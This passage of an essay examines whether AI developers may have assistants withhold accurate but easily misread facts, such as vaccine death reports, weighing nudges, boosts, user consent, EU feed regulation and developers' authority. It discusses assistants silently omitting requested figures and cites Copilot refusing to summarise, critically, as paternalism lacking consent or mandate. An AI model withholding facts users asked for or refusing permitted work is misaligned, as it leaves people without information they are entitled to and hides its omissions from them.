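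These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the search, but the study was observational, so it can't show that Overviews caused them. The researchers also collected the search pages in April, when some Overviews may have differed from the ones people saw in March. A later experiment gives better evidence of cause because Agarwal (2026) randomly assigned people to use Google with or without Overviews. When an Overview appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. According to ProMarket, the experiment followed more than 1,000 people for two weeks in early 2026.

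The click figures weaken the defence that an omitted fact remains accessible because the answer links to it. If people opened cited sources at the rate Chapekis and colleagues found, about 10 in 1,000 visits to an answer about vaccine safety would lead to a click on one, and not all of those readers would find the count there. People worried about a vaccine may click more often, but on a phone they might not see any sources until they expand the Overview. Fewer clicks don't show that people are worse informed, since someone who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol may have no reason to open a link.

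Another limitation of citations is that they show where a statement came from but not which facts the answer leaves out, and more clicking wouldn't change that. Mentioning the count in the answer itself would reach even readers who never open a link.

AI answers could also make traffic a worse proxy for quality. Suppose a local newspaper gets 6,000 visits a week from Facebook and 4,000 from search engines. If Overviews appeared on all of those searches and reduced clicks by 40%, search visits would fall to 2,400. The paper's ratio of Facebook visits to other visits would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, and a rule like Click-Gap would be more likely to demote it even though its journalism hadn't changed.

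## Nudges and boosts as alternatives to filtering

An assistant has to present facts in some order, so instead of hiding a fact, a developer could choose an order that helps users judge it. This would be an epistemic nudge, which steers people's beliefs by changing how information is presented, without removing any of it. A boost builds people's own skill at judging information. Both matter to the case for filtering because the burden-of-proof condition requires a filter to do better than the alternatives.

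Suppose the assistant tells everyone who asks about deaths reported after vaccination that the authorities received 400 reports, and that about 1,900 people in the vaccinated group would have died that week anyway. Users who read the 400 first may be alarmed before they reach the comparison. If the developer puts the 1,900 first so that users already have something to compare the 400 with, that order is a nudge. The 1,900 itself is extra information, which users get in either order.

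As a boost, the assistant could show the user how to calculate the 1,900 expected deaths from the size of the vaccinated group and the ordinary death rate. The user could then try the method on another vaccine that a million people have had. About 190 of them would die in an ordinary week, and the authorities have received 190 reports.

A user who has learned only to compare reported deaths with expected deaths will conclude that nothing is wrong. But the first vaccine's 400 reports suggested that only about a fifth of deaths get reported. If the same is true here, about 900 people have died, nearly five times the expected number. The lesson therefore also has to cover unreported deaths, or people will learn to dismiss a real warning sign.

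### Steering a belief or giving a reason

Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, describes two responses to the discovery that irrelevant factors influence people's judgments. We can train people to resist these factors, or we can use the factors to steer people towards better judgments, as most nudges do. He concentrates on nudges that work through quick, automatic thinking, such as framing a claim persuasively or mentioning it first. A nudge differs from brainwashing because the person can still revise the belief when new evidence arrives.

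Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for Judging that p*, object that quick thinking is often rational. If you take a new phone out of your pocket, your friend will instantly believe that you own one because you have shown her good evidence. They propose that an influence on someone's belief is a nudge when the strength of the reasons it provides doesn't explain its effect. For example, a well-liked actor's appearance in a campaign advertisement is some evidence for the politician's claims, but the campaign hopes the actor's soothing voice will persuade people far more than that evidence should.

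Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that well-designed nudges don't bypass reasoning, because they give reasons to mental mechanisms that evolved or developed to respond to such reasons. As Grundmann explains the view, making an option prominent implicitly recommends it. A user who knows an assistant is reliable could reasonably infer that what it mentions first is important.

Grundmann (2021), in a reply to critics that is also called *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, accepts that many nudges could work this way but doubts that they all do. Registering people as organ donors unless they opt out has much more effect than openly asking them to donate, even though the request is a clearer recommendation. He also cites Solomon Asch's experiment on judging the length of lines, in which people agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer 37% of the time. They seem to have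 responded to social pressure despite strong visual evidence against the group's answer. An assistant that told users "most people find this figure reassuring" might have a similar effect whether or not the figure was reassuring.

### Whether a nudged belief can be knowledge

In Grundmann's main example, a court has convicted John, a charismatic party leader, of murder. His supporters ignore overwhelming evidence that he did it. Alicia, who handles the court's public relations, publishes unflattering pictures of him and describes the trial in a way that makes him seem suspicious. Mia, one of his supporters, comes to dislike John and therefore believes, correctly, that he is guilty.

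Grundmann argues that Mia can know this even though she isn't responding to the evidence. He assumes that a belief is knowledge if the method behind it couldn't easily have produced a false one. Believing whatever an unflattering picture suggests is a terrible method by itself, but it may be a good one if the method includes Alicia and she knows the truth, wants people to believe it, and nudges them consistently and effectively. By the same reasoning, a reliable assistant could give users knowledge by nudging them.

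He presents this conclusion as conditional, because many philosophers think that knowledge must also rest on good evidence or on the believer's own ability. Piedrahita and Vermaire find it hard to accept that a belief produced by blatant bias could be knowledge. They imagine a prosecutor who wins a conviction by exploiting a juror's racism. They argue that the juror doesn't know that the defendant is guilty, even if he is and the prosecutor only ever uses this tactic against guilty people.

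They suggest a less controversial route to knowledge, the "enabling nudge", which removes a distraction so that people can respond to evidence they already have. Putting the 1,900 first could be such a nudge. It keeps the alarm from distracting the user, whose belief then rests on the two numbers.

A developer could test this by changing the numbers. If the authorities had received 5,000 reports, reading the 1,900 figure first should make users more worried about the vaccine. A soothing tone would probably calm them in both cases, just as unflattering pictures could turn people against an innocent man. Ordering information so that users can tell a dangerous vaccine from a safe one is much easier to defend than using a tone that only reassures them.

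### Bubble wrap and lazy thinkers

In *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, Meehan (2024) asks whether nudges can cure intellectual vices such as closed-mindedness and dogmatism. She imagines Harry, who gets all his news from unreliable right-wing sources. His flatmate offers him a discount on a trusted newspaper, warns him about his usual sources and leaves neutral news on the television. Harry's beliefs may improve, but he will go back to his old habits once the flatmate stops. Meehan compares the nudges to bubble wrap around a vase, which makes the vase less likely to break while it is wrapped but leaves it fragile.

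She also worries that repeated nudging could create a new vice, because people who get accurate beliefs without thinking may stop using their critical abilities, which then weaken. She builds on an argument by Evan Riley, who thinks that constant nudging can be unjust because it denies people the chance to learn to reason well. In his example, university advisers steer undecided students towards suitable courses, and the students miss a chance to practise making such decisions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* similarly warns that badly designed AI systems could cause "cognitive deskilling".

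Meehan is probably right that presenting facts in a better order won't make a dogmatic user open-minded. But someone deciding whether to have a vaccine this afternoon needs an accurate belief now, and a nudge that provides one is useful even if it leaves their character unchanged. Her objection is stronger when people rely on an assistant every day, because they may never practise judging evidence without it.

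Filtering has the same weakness. Fratantonio argues that strong forms of epistemic paternalism may correct particular mistakes but are unlikely to make someone a better thinker in general, and she is more optimistic about nudging. Showing a user both numbers in a helpful order at least gives them the material to learn how the numbers fit together, which they lack if the count is filtered out.

### Which nudges and boosts are paternalistic

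With either a nudge or a boost, the developer aims to improve the user's beliefs. Whether it is epistemically paternalistic depends on how the assistant delivers it.

| What the assistant does | Does it limit the user's inquiry? | Does it ask first? | Is it epistemic paternalism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both numbers, with expected deaths first | Hardly | No | Barely, if at all |
| Puts the count after four paragraphs on clinical trials | Yes, if users are likely to miss it | No | Yes |
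| Gives both numbers and offers a lesson | No | Yes | No |
| Withholds the count until the user finishes a lesson | Yes | No | Yes |

A boost can be more paternalistic than a nudge, even though teaching may seem more respectful than steering. A compulsory lesson withholds a figure users asked for until they finish the lesson, whereas reordering the information still gives them the figure straight away.

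Telling users about a nudge makes it easier to resist, but the developer has still made the decision without consulting them. The assistant could say, "I've put the expected deaths first because people often misread the count." The developer would lose less by disclosing this than by disclosing a filter, since the user already has the count and doesn't need to look for it elsewhere. The nudge might also keep some of its effect. Grundmann predicts that shoppers who learned that a supermarket had arranged its shelves at random would still slightly prefer products at eye level.

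Disclosing some nudges, however, would undermine the beliefs they produce. A user who realises that only a soothing tone has reassured her has good reason to doubt her belief, unless she has other grounds for trusting the assistant. If a developer would be embarrassed to explain a nudge to the people it affects, the nudge probably doesn't work by giving them good reasons.

An easy way to decline protects users' inquiry more than disclosure does. If a user can write "just the number, please" and get it, even an unrequested explanation hardly limits their inquiry. An opt-out in a settings menu that few people open protects it much less.

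### What the evidence measures

Some of the best-known results on nudging concern behaviour, which can change even when beliefs don't. Meehan describes a Michigan policy that requires parents to attend an education session at the local health department before they can exempt a child from vaccination. Compared with 2014, exemptions fell by 39% statewide and by 60% in the Detroit area.

These are large reductions, but the policy, also known as the "Inconvenience Model", combined a boost with an obstacle. Some parents may have learned something at the session, while others may have had their children vaccinated because they didn't want to make the trip. The figures don't show how many parents changed their minds about vaccines, so they are weak evidence that a compulsory lesson would improve the beliefs of an assistant's users.

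Organ donation is a poor guide to how nudges affect beliefs, for a similar reason. Piedrahita and Vermaire think that automatic registration can work without affecting what people believe, because people never get round to opting out. An assistant can't make users believe that vaccines are safe by setting a default, so a developer can't assume that nudges will affect beliefs as strongly as they affect registrations.

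Other interventions target misinformation, and some don't suit a number that is true but misleading. An accuracy prompt, which asks people to consider whether a claim is true, can help someone who would otherwise share a false headline without thinking. But the vaccine count is accurate, so a user could correctly conclude that it was true and might still misread it. A better prompt would be "What would you need to compare this with?"

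Lateral reading has a similar limit. It means leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what other sources say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. The technique can expose a fake medical institute, but the count comes from a real health authority and would pass the check. Lateral reading would help only if the user also looked for an explanation of the count.

Inoculation is a closer match. It shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. An assistant could invent an alarming headline about the number of people who died within a week of eating bread, and ask what is wrong with it. The number would be enormous because almost everyone eats bread. A user who spots this flaw may recognise it again when a website presents the count of deaths after vaccination as proof of danger.

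Inoculation may make people suspicious of everything. Jackson gives the example of a teacher who pushes scepticism so hard that students care more about avoiding falsehoods than about finding truths. A test of inoculation should therefore also measure whether people still take accurate warnings seriously.

A boost should also help with questions that weren't part of the lesson. The AI conversations about conspiracy theories had mixed effects on beliefs about later events, but they were designed to correct a particular belief, not to teach a skill. An assistant that taught the skill directly might do better. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* predicts that future systems will adapt their teaching to each learner.

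### When softer means are not enough

Some users don't have time for a lesson. A parent whose child is next in line at a vaccination clinic can't work through an exercise on death rates, but can read one sentence that gives the expected number of deaths. Urgency is therefore a reason to choose an explanation over a boost, but it does little to support leaving out the count.

Other users are unwilling to learn. Grundmann thinks nudging may be attractive when education fails, because more evidence won't help someone who doesn't respond to it. His argument applies to people like John's supporters, but less clearly to users who ask an assistant for a figure, since many of them have never seen the number they need to compare it with.

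Even when teaching works, its effects can fade. In the trial that compared tables with written passages, most of the tables' advantage had gone after six weeks. Fading matters more for a boost than for a nudge or an explanation, because the assistant can repeat those whenever someone asks for the count, while a boost's main attraction is that people can use the skill without the assistant.

The earlier calculation about 1,000 users helps show how well these methods have to work. Preventing a misreading was worth 3 points, a careful reader lost 1 point by not seeing the count, and leaving it out gained 200 points overall. Suppose a lesson prevents only 30 misreadings, a gain of 90 points. If the same users later meet four similar statistics on other websites, where the assistant's filter can't help them, and the lesson prevents 30 misreadings of each, its total gain is 450 points, compared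 with the filter's 200.

If the lesson's effect on those later statistics fades to a third, it prevents 30 misreadings now and 40 later, for a gain of 210 points, barely more than the omission's. If only half of the users agree to take the lesson, the gain falls to 105 points, which is less than the omission's. A warning can also do worse than the omission by making readers too suspicious. If it prevents 100 misreadings but leads 150 careful readers to dismiss the count, it gains only 300 − 150 = 150 points.

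So a filter could beat a weak boost or a clumsy warning, but a developer that has compared its filter only with one of these hasn't met the burden-of-proof condition. In one reply, an assistant can give the expected deaths first, explain the count in a sentence and offer a lesson to anyone who wants one. That reply can beat the omission even if it leaves most misreadings uncorrected, as long as it doesn't make the other users distrust an accurate figure. The developer should test the filter against the best reply of this kind that it can write.

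## Prior, hypothetical and configurable consent

A developer that wants to withhold information can ask users whether they want it withheld. Suppose a woman who has just learned that she has cancer tells an assistant, "Do not show me survival statistics", and it explains her treatment options without them. The figures are accurate and relevant, but she has decided for herself how to inquire into her illness. The filter doesn't meet the non-consultation condition, so it isn't epistemic paternalism on the standard definition. The developer also doesn't need evidence that she would misread the figures, because her request is reason enough to leave them out.

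### When agreement makes no difference

Shane Ryan challenges the claim that consent always rules out paternalism with the example of a Victorian wife who wants her husband to make her important decisions. Rubel and colleagues find the example convincing. It may be convincing because her husband would make those decisions whether or not she wanted him to.

A developer is in the husband's position if it has already trained its assistant to leave survival statistics out of every answer. The woman with cancer gets what she asked for only by coincidence, since the assistant would still leave the figures out if she changed her mind. Croce's reading of the non-consultation condition correctly counts this as paternalism, because the developer never asked her. But it fails to count a case where the developer asks and she agrees, even if the developer would have ignored a refusal. So a request rules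 out paternalism only if the developer leaves the statistics out because of the request and would stop if she withdrew it.

The wife in the example grew up with norms that taught her to defer, which also raises a doubt about where her wish came from. An assistant could have a similar influence. Some of the Claude users described earlier asked its permission for basic decisions, and if an assistant had encouraged a user to think she couldn't cope with numbers, her request not to see them would carry less weight. But a developer that dismissed every request it thought unwise would again be overriding its users, including any who knew exactly what they were giving up, as Ingelfinger, the cancer specialist, did when he let another doctor take charge of his treatment.

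### Advance requests and terms of service

Developers can also claim that users agreed to filtering when they accepted the terms of service. Suppose the terms state that the company "may adjust answers to improve their quality". Accepting such terms is much weaker consent than the cancer patient's request.

| | "Do not show me survival statistics" | Accepting the terms of service |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows that the figures exist and why she wants to avoid them | Users may not know that anything is missing |
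| Specificity | She names one kind of fact | The clause could cover almost any omission |
| Freedom to withdraw | She can ask for the figures in her next message | Users have to stop using the product |

Clearer terms of service would make a user's consent better informed and more specific. If the terms listed the vaccine count as something the assistant leaves out, a user who read them would at least know where to look for it. But she still couldn't refuse that one rule without refusing the whole service.

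Social media feeds already allow something like the patient's request. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (2024) describes settings on TikTok and Meta's platforms that let users filter out words or hashtags they choose. These filters are specific but crude, so someone who blocks "survival" will miss camping posts that use the word and still see a post about "five-year outlook".

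### When the user changes her mind

Three weeks later, the patient asks the assistant what share of people with her cancer are alive after five years. If her earlier request covered only what the assistant should volunteer, the new question replaces it and the assistant should answer.

The case would be harder if she had written, "Don't tell me even if I ask, because I get frightened at night." Refusing would respect her earlier decision but override her present one. She may have a good reason for changing her mind, such as an unforeseen choice between two treatments. But she can't forget the figure once she has seen it. The assistant could remind her of what she wrote and ask whether she wants the figure now. If she says yes, the assistant should tell her, because otherwise she has lost the freedom to withdraw her earlier request. Refusing would also be paternalistic on Croce's reading,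 since the assistant would know what she wants and disregard it.

People may also want a filter only for a while. In *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content*, a study by the British communications regulator Ofcom, some participants imagined using filters temporarily. Others may forget that they have a filter. According to Social Media Today, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that when the company tested a feed limited to accounts people follow, "a bunch of people" forgot they were in it. A patient who has forgotten that she asked not to see survival statistics could mistake an answer without them for a complete one. A short note such as "I've left out survival figures, as you asked" would prevent this.

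### What users would accept if asked

Most users never make a request like the patient's, so a developer may appeal to what they would agree to. That could mean what a particular user would accept, given her own values, or what any reasonable person would accept. *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a related distinction between judging someone's values by a standard within her own outlook, including that of her "ideal" self, and judging them by a standard wholly outside it.

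A particular patient may consent to different omissions than a reasonable person would. A reasonable person might accept an assistant that leaves survival statistics out of its first reply, since anyone can ask for them, but a retired actuary who makes every decision by the numbers would not. Another patient, who has often told the assistant that statistics keep her awake, would probably accept leaving out relapse rates as well, although many reasonable people would want them.

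Hypothetical consent is not actual consent, because the user has not given permission or had the chance to refuse. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient has to rely on what the patient would want, but an assistant can ask its user. Asking takes one sentence, and it prevents a mistake if the developer has wrongly predicted what the user wants.

The definitions differ on whether a developer that guesses users' wishes wrongly is a paternalist. Ryan bases his condition on what the paternalist *believes* the other person wants, because someone can act without regard to another's wishes while falsely believing that he is following them. So if a developer sincerely but wrongly thinks users want the vaccine count left out, and would stop if it learned otherwise, it is not a paternalist on Ryan's definition, but it is on Croce's reading because it didn't ask. Croce's reading seems better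 for this purpose, since Ryan's would let a developer avoid counting as a paternalist by never finding out what users want.

Hypothetical consent can still justify some decisions. A good prediction of what a particular user would accept can justify how an assistant orders a reply, or its not raising a subject unprompted, until the user says otherwise. What reasonable people would accept can justify a rule that burdens each person only slightly and that a company can't negotiate with everyone individually. Rubel and colleagues defend Click-Gap on this basis. Neither kind of hypothetical consent can justify withholding the vaccine count from a user who has just asked for it, because asking shows that they don't accept the omission.

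### Settings in assistants

Settings let users give actual consent without writing a new request each time. The main one in assistants is "custom instructions", a box where users describe in ordinary language how they want the model to behave. The cancer patient could put her request there. But when Clark and colleagues reviewed the policies and features of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, they found no tool for checking whether a model had followed such preferences. This matters especially for filters, because a user who writes "never leave out relevant figures" can't tell when one has been left out, whereas a user who asks for citations can see whether they are there.

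Clark and colleagues propose describing each user's preferences more exactly, partly with a number between 0 and 1. A user at 0 wants as little false information as possible, even if the answers cover less, and a user at 1 wants the fullest coverage, even if more errors get through. A slider for this would be clearer than a paragraph of instructions, but it wouldn't settle what to do with the vaccine count. The count is true, and someone who sets the slider to 0 hasn't asked the assistant to hide truths that other people misread.

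An adult setting, which unlocks explicit material for people who confirm their age, is even less specific. Turning it on shows a user is willing to see sexual or violent content. It reveals almost nothing about whether they want survival statistics, so a developer shouldn't treat leaving it off as a request to be protected from upsetting facts.

### The EU's rules for feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates such settings for feeds. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) explains that Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to let users change those factors, but any control they offer must be easy to reach. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, meaning it doesn't select posts using what the company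 has inferred about the user.

In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled that Facebook and Instagram had violated both articles. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains that the platforms returned users to the profiled feed whenever they started a new session or moved between sections. The court held that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices after they closed and reopened the app.

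In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. However, the judges thought the other feed was easy enough to find, because people recognise the small downward arrow beside "For You" as the sign of a menu. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. EDRi's *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026) alleges something similar against YouTube.

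A control can exist and still be of little use. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, had described the controls on Facebook and Instagram as "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court found that they didn't meet that standard. EY may have examined a different version, but *Beyond the Checkbox* also criticises such audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

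Even a perfect Article 38 control wouldn't let users refuse epistemic paternalism. A rule like Click-Gap demotes a website for everyone, regardless of what the company knows about each user, so it could still operate in a feed without profiling. Users would need a separate switch to consent to the rule or refuse it.

### What a default means when few people change it

Many more people say they want different settings than seem to change them. *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*, by the campaign group People vs Big Tech, reports a survey the group commissioned in France, Germany and Ireland. It found that 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling by default and 9% opposed this. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* surveyed 6,217 people in six countries and found that about 20% said they would opt out of personalised feeds themselves.

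There is little data on how often people change such settings. The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls the use of Article 38's option modest but gives no number, and Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to help it learn how often users switch. The best evidence comes from tools for teenagers. Chapman and Steinberg's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a study of internal documents from American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok, reports that very few minors, often below 2%, adopted safety features such as screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. Adults might be more willing to change a setting that affects what they learn about a vaccine, but a developer shouldn't assume it.

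People may keep a default because they like it. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial of a recommender system with visible controls. Participants changed settings 248 times, yet they clicked on 65% of standard personalised recommendations and 62% of more diverse ones. Mosseri claims that satisfaction drops sharply when people switch off Instagram's ranking, though he has an obvious interest in the matter.

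It can also mean that people don't know they have a choice, or find making it too much trouble. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* cites research showing that fewer than half of users in Germany, Britain and the United States knew that algorithms curated their feeds. Many respondents in WIK's survey of 3,252 consumers, *Verbrauchererfahrungen mit DSA-relevanten Einstellungen und dem Umgang mit problematischen Inhalten*, gave up configuring a service before finishing.

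A developer could find out how much its default reveals about users' preferences by varying it at random. Suppose an assistant has a filter that hides easily misread figures, and the filter starts on for half of users and off for the rest. If 2% of each group change the setting, 98% of the first group seem to have accepted the filter and 98% of the second to have rejected it. These can't both be real preferences, because the groups are alike. About 2% of users want the filter enough to turn it on, about 2% want the figures enough to turn the filter off, and the other 96% keep whatever they get.

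Some people who keep the filter may not want it. If 20% of users didn't want it but only 2% turned it off, 18 of every 98 people who still had it would have it against their wishes. The developer is therefore deciding for nearly everyone, and has to justify the default much as if there were no switch. The switch still protects the nurse who knows about it and uses it.

A filter that is off by default is usually easier to defend, because people who see a figure they dislike can ask not to see more, while people who never see it don't know there is anything to object to. Survival statistics are an exception. One unwanted figure can do lasting harm, so the assistant should ask before giving any. A draft Australian law takes a similar approach to feeds and would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. An assistant could avoid the choice fatigue that concerned the Amsterdam court by asking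 when the subject first comes up and remembering the answer.

### Choosing without knowing what it is

A person may need to know what a fact is to decide whether she wants to know it, and by then it is too late to avoid it. An assistant can avoid this problem by first saying only what kind of fact it is: "There are figures for how many people with this cancer are alive after five years. Do you want them?" The patient learns what the figures are about but not whether they are good or bad.

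This works only if the assistant would ask the same question whatever the figures showed. Suppose half of the patients who consult it have a poor outlook, and it asks 90% of them but only 10% of the others, because it sees no need to ask before giving good news. A patient who gets the question can work out that her outlook is 90% likely to be poor. If the assistant asks everyone, that probability stays at 50%. A policy of volunteering only good news has the same fault, because patients can learn that silence suggests bad news.

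The description also has to be specific enough to inform the decision without giving away the information. "Some information about your illness" gives the patient no basis for a decision, while "the reason your doctor may advise against surgery" tells her most of what is being withheld. Sometimes no description works. If Mustard told Peacock that he was leaving out where Scarlett was on the evening of the murder, he would raise the suspicion he wanted to prevent.

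The vaccine count doesn't pose this difficulty for the user who asked for it, because they named the kind of information themselves. A user who asks only whether the vaccine is safe may not know that a count exists, but the assistant can mention it without giving the number. It should do so whether the count is above or below the expected number of deaths, because an offer made only when the count is high would be a warning.

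## Whether private developers have the authority to filter

A developer that filters without its users' consent needs some other authority to do so, and showing that the filter improves their beliefs doesn't establish that authority. Suppose the judge in the burglary trial has admitted the earlier conviction, which appears only in a document that the jurors will read in the jury room. A court clerk expects them to give the conviction too much weight, so he secretly removes the page. On the earlier figures, he has improved the jurors' judgment, but he had no authority to remove the page, and the prosecutor can't challenge the removal because she doesn't know the page is gone.

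A judge has the authority to exclude evidence even when she does so mistakenly and the jurors reach a worse judgment as a result. So whether a filter improves beliefs is a separate question from whether a particular body may impose it. Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition covers only the first question. Under his alignment condition, a lack of authority would count as a non-epistemic reason against the filter.

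### A court, a regulator and a developer

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) sets out what people who govern owe to those they govern. Those who govern must use no more power than their purpose requires and follow clear rules that everyone can read in advance. Anyone who faces an adverse decision must be able to see the reasons for it and contest it, and the public must be able to replace the decision-makers. The table applies similar standards to an American federal court, the FDA and an AI developer.

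| | Federal court | FDA | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Constitution and statutes | Statutes | None to improve users' beliefs, only a contract with them |
| Published rules | Rules of evidence | Regulations, usually after public comment | General principles from some developers |
| Reasons given | Often brief, but on the record | Must explain its rules | Sometimes for a refusal, none for a silent omission |
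| Appeal | To a higher court | Companies can sue, as in *Pearson* | Users can ask again or complain to the company |
| Limits in time | Jurors' restrictions end with the trial | Rules usually last until someone changes them | Filters last until the developer changes them |
| Removal of decision-makers | Congress can impeach judges, but rarely does | The president can dismiss the commissioner | Boards and investors can replace executives, but users can't |

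The court and the regulator meet some standards poorly. Federal judges are very hard to remove, the FDA's adequate-provision option dates from 1969, and jurors can't appeal an exclusion. But the lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded, and each has a reason to object if the ruling is wrong. When an assistant silently leaves out the vaccine count, the developer's employees may be the only people who know.

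### Governing without giving orders

A developer could reply that it doesn't govern anyone, since it gives users no orders and can't punish them. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, answers with a thought experiment about an online world called Pre-Emptopolis. Its designers make no laws and instead build the software so that nobody can do what they disapprove of. The inhabitants could obviously still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible there. A theory that treats authority as only the right to coerce people or make laws leaves no room for that question.

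Lazar concludes that authority is a right to govern, which includes settling and implementing a community's norms, even if no one has to obey an order. On this view, a company that trains a model to follow certain principles governs the model's users. The model also exercises some of that power, because the principles are vague and it has to interpret them for each request. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that such design choices are governance and need procedural and substantive limits.

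Lazar also points out that law has two useful features almost by accident. A law has to be public, because people can't follow a rule they don't know about, and they can disobey it if they think it is unjust. A filter works even if users don't know about it or cooperate with it. Users who never learn that an assistant omits the vaccine count can't protest against the rule.

The obvious objection is that a newspaper editor also leaves out facts every day, and nobody asks what mandate she has. Lazar can accept this, because he thinks the standards can be very permissive when little is at stake. A newspaper's readers all see much the same edition, so its rivals can point out what is missing, whereas an assistant writes a separate reply for each user. Newspaper readers also haven't usually asked the paper a direct question. These differences make the editor's choices easier to justify, but they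 are differences of degree. A small assistant that only recommends recipes probably needs no more of a mandate than the newspaper does.

### Ownership, contract and expertise

A developer owns its model and may decide what kind of product to sell. It can offer a maths tutor that refuses to discuss vaccines, for example, as long as it doesn't advertise the tutor as a source of medical advice. But ownership gives it less authority to limit what users learn from a product sold as a general assistant. As Donohue argues about Facebook's feed, owning a platform doesn't entitle the owner to make every decision about it alone.

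Users' acceptance of vague terms of service adds little to a developer's authority to filter, and clearer terms wouldn't solve two further problems that Lazar identifies. Consent carries moral weight only if people have a reasonable alternative, and one person's consent can't bind others. If a journalist accepts an assistant's filter and writes an article based on its answers, her readers also miss the vaccine count, though they never agreed to the filter.

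Expertise can show that a filter is likely to work, but Lazar denies that competence gives anyone the right to govern. Lazar thinks even a wise and kind dictator lacks that right, because his subjects are not his equals and don't govern themselves. Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to experts. As Lazar summarises it, we have reason to obey the law insofar as we reliably do better by obeying it than by judging for ourselves. By the same logic, a user might have good reason to accept the conclusions of a very reliable assistant.

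However, Raz's account is about directives that people can follow. A user can accept or reject an assistant's advice not to treat the count as evidence of danger. An assistant that hides the count gives no directive, so Raz's account supports reliable advice much better than it supports a hidden filter.

### Users' freedom to leave

Users who dislike what an assistant leaves out can switch to another, which limits the developer's power. Switching works best against open refusals. El Touny, for example, went to other assistants for her summaries after Copilot refused.

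El Touny asks what would happen to someone whose employer or country allowed only Copilot. Even people with a free choice may find it hard to switch. A nurse who objects to one missing statistic might have to give up an assistant that remembers her projects and handles her paperwork well. She may reasonably stay without accepting the omission. Switching may also change nothing if both products run on the same underlying model.

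One provider's size isn't enough to show that people lack alternatives. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, equivalent to roughly a third of the population, but many of them may use other assistants too. A better measure of concentration would be how many people could easily find a fact elsewhere when one assistant leaves it out. It would have to count independent policies as well as companies, because ten assistants offer little choice if all ten developers leave out the same figure for fear of the same lawsuit.

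The studies of refusals described earlier suggest that assistants' policies are similar on some subjects, such as violent crime, and quite different on others, such as politics, where someone who wanted a full answer might have to use a foreign assistant. Being able to switch doesn't help a user who doesn't know that anything is missing.

Freedom to leave does more to limit power than to authorise it. Even if defendants could choose between two courthouses, the clerk still wouldn't have the right to remove pages from the jurors' papers.

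### Public participation in setting the rules

A developer could instead ask the public to help write its rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Such exercises can reveal principles that employees would have missed. But the company chooses the questions and the participants, and can ignore the answers. A thousand Americans also can't authorise rules for users in India or Brazil.

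Lazar makes a similar point about Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. He thinks the board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. In his view, authority has to come from the people subject to power, through democratic procedures.

Participation would give the developer more authority if it committed in advance to follow the result and let the people affected choose the participants. Even then, a vote on general principles wouldn't settle which particular filters to use. Someone who votes for "be honest" and "protect people from misinformation" hasn't said what to do about an accurate count that people often misread. If 80% of users voted to leave the count out, the developer would have a much better case for omitting it by default. But refusing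 it to the other 20% when they asked would still use more power than necessary, since giving it to them would take nothing from the majority.

### Epistemic domination

*On Epistemic Domination*, a post by the philosopher Keith Harris on the Blog of the APA, describes the kind of power a developer has even when it filters nothing. One party epistemically dominates another when it can control the other's evidence and the other can't do the same in return. Harris thinks having this capacity is enough, even if it is never used. An assistant that gives the vaccine count today may leave it out next month if the developer retrains it, and the user has no say.

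Harris doesn't claim that domination is always harmful or badly motivated. Parents dominate their young children in this way and often use the power well, and he thinks some epistemic domination is practically inevitable because specialists control much of the evidence in their fields. Lazar explains that such power can be objectionable even when people use it well, because those subject to it risk wrongful interference, stand below the powerful in a hierarchy and have less control over the shared terms of their lives. Good decisions reduce the risk of interference but don't remove the hierarchy.

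Domination comes in degrees, which answers the possible objection that a concept covering parents, scientists and dictators is too broad to condemn anything. Harris says that prominent media figures have less of this power because audiences have many other sources, while an authoritarian state has more because it can also block the alternatives. A developer falls between them because it can't stop users from searching elsewhere, but it can omit a fact without giving them a reason to search. Harris says some authoritarian states use a similar method, making unwelcome information inconvenient to find because outright bans attract suspicion.

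The degree of domination also depends on who can check the filter. Publishing the rules would help, but it would also make the filter easier to get around. Lazar suggests a way to reduce this conflict. The armed forces can explain their decisions about secret military systems privately to elected representatives, without telling the enemy. Similarly, a developer could give an independent body its full list of omissions and the evidence for each. This would let somebody outside the company object, though it wouldn't satisfy a user who wanted the count.

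### Developers have to decide something

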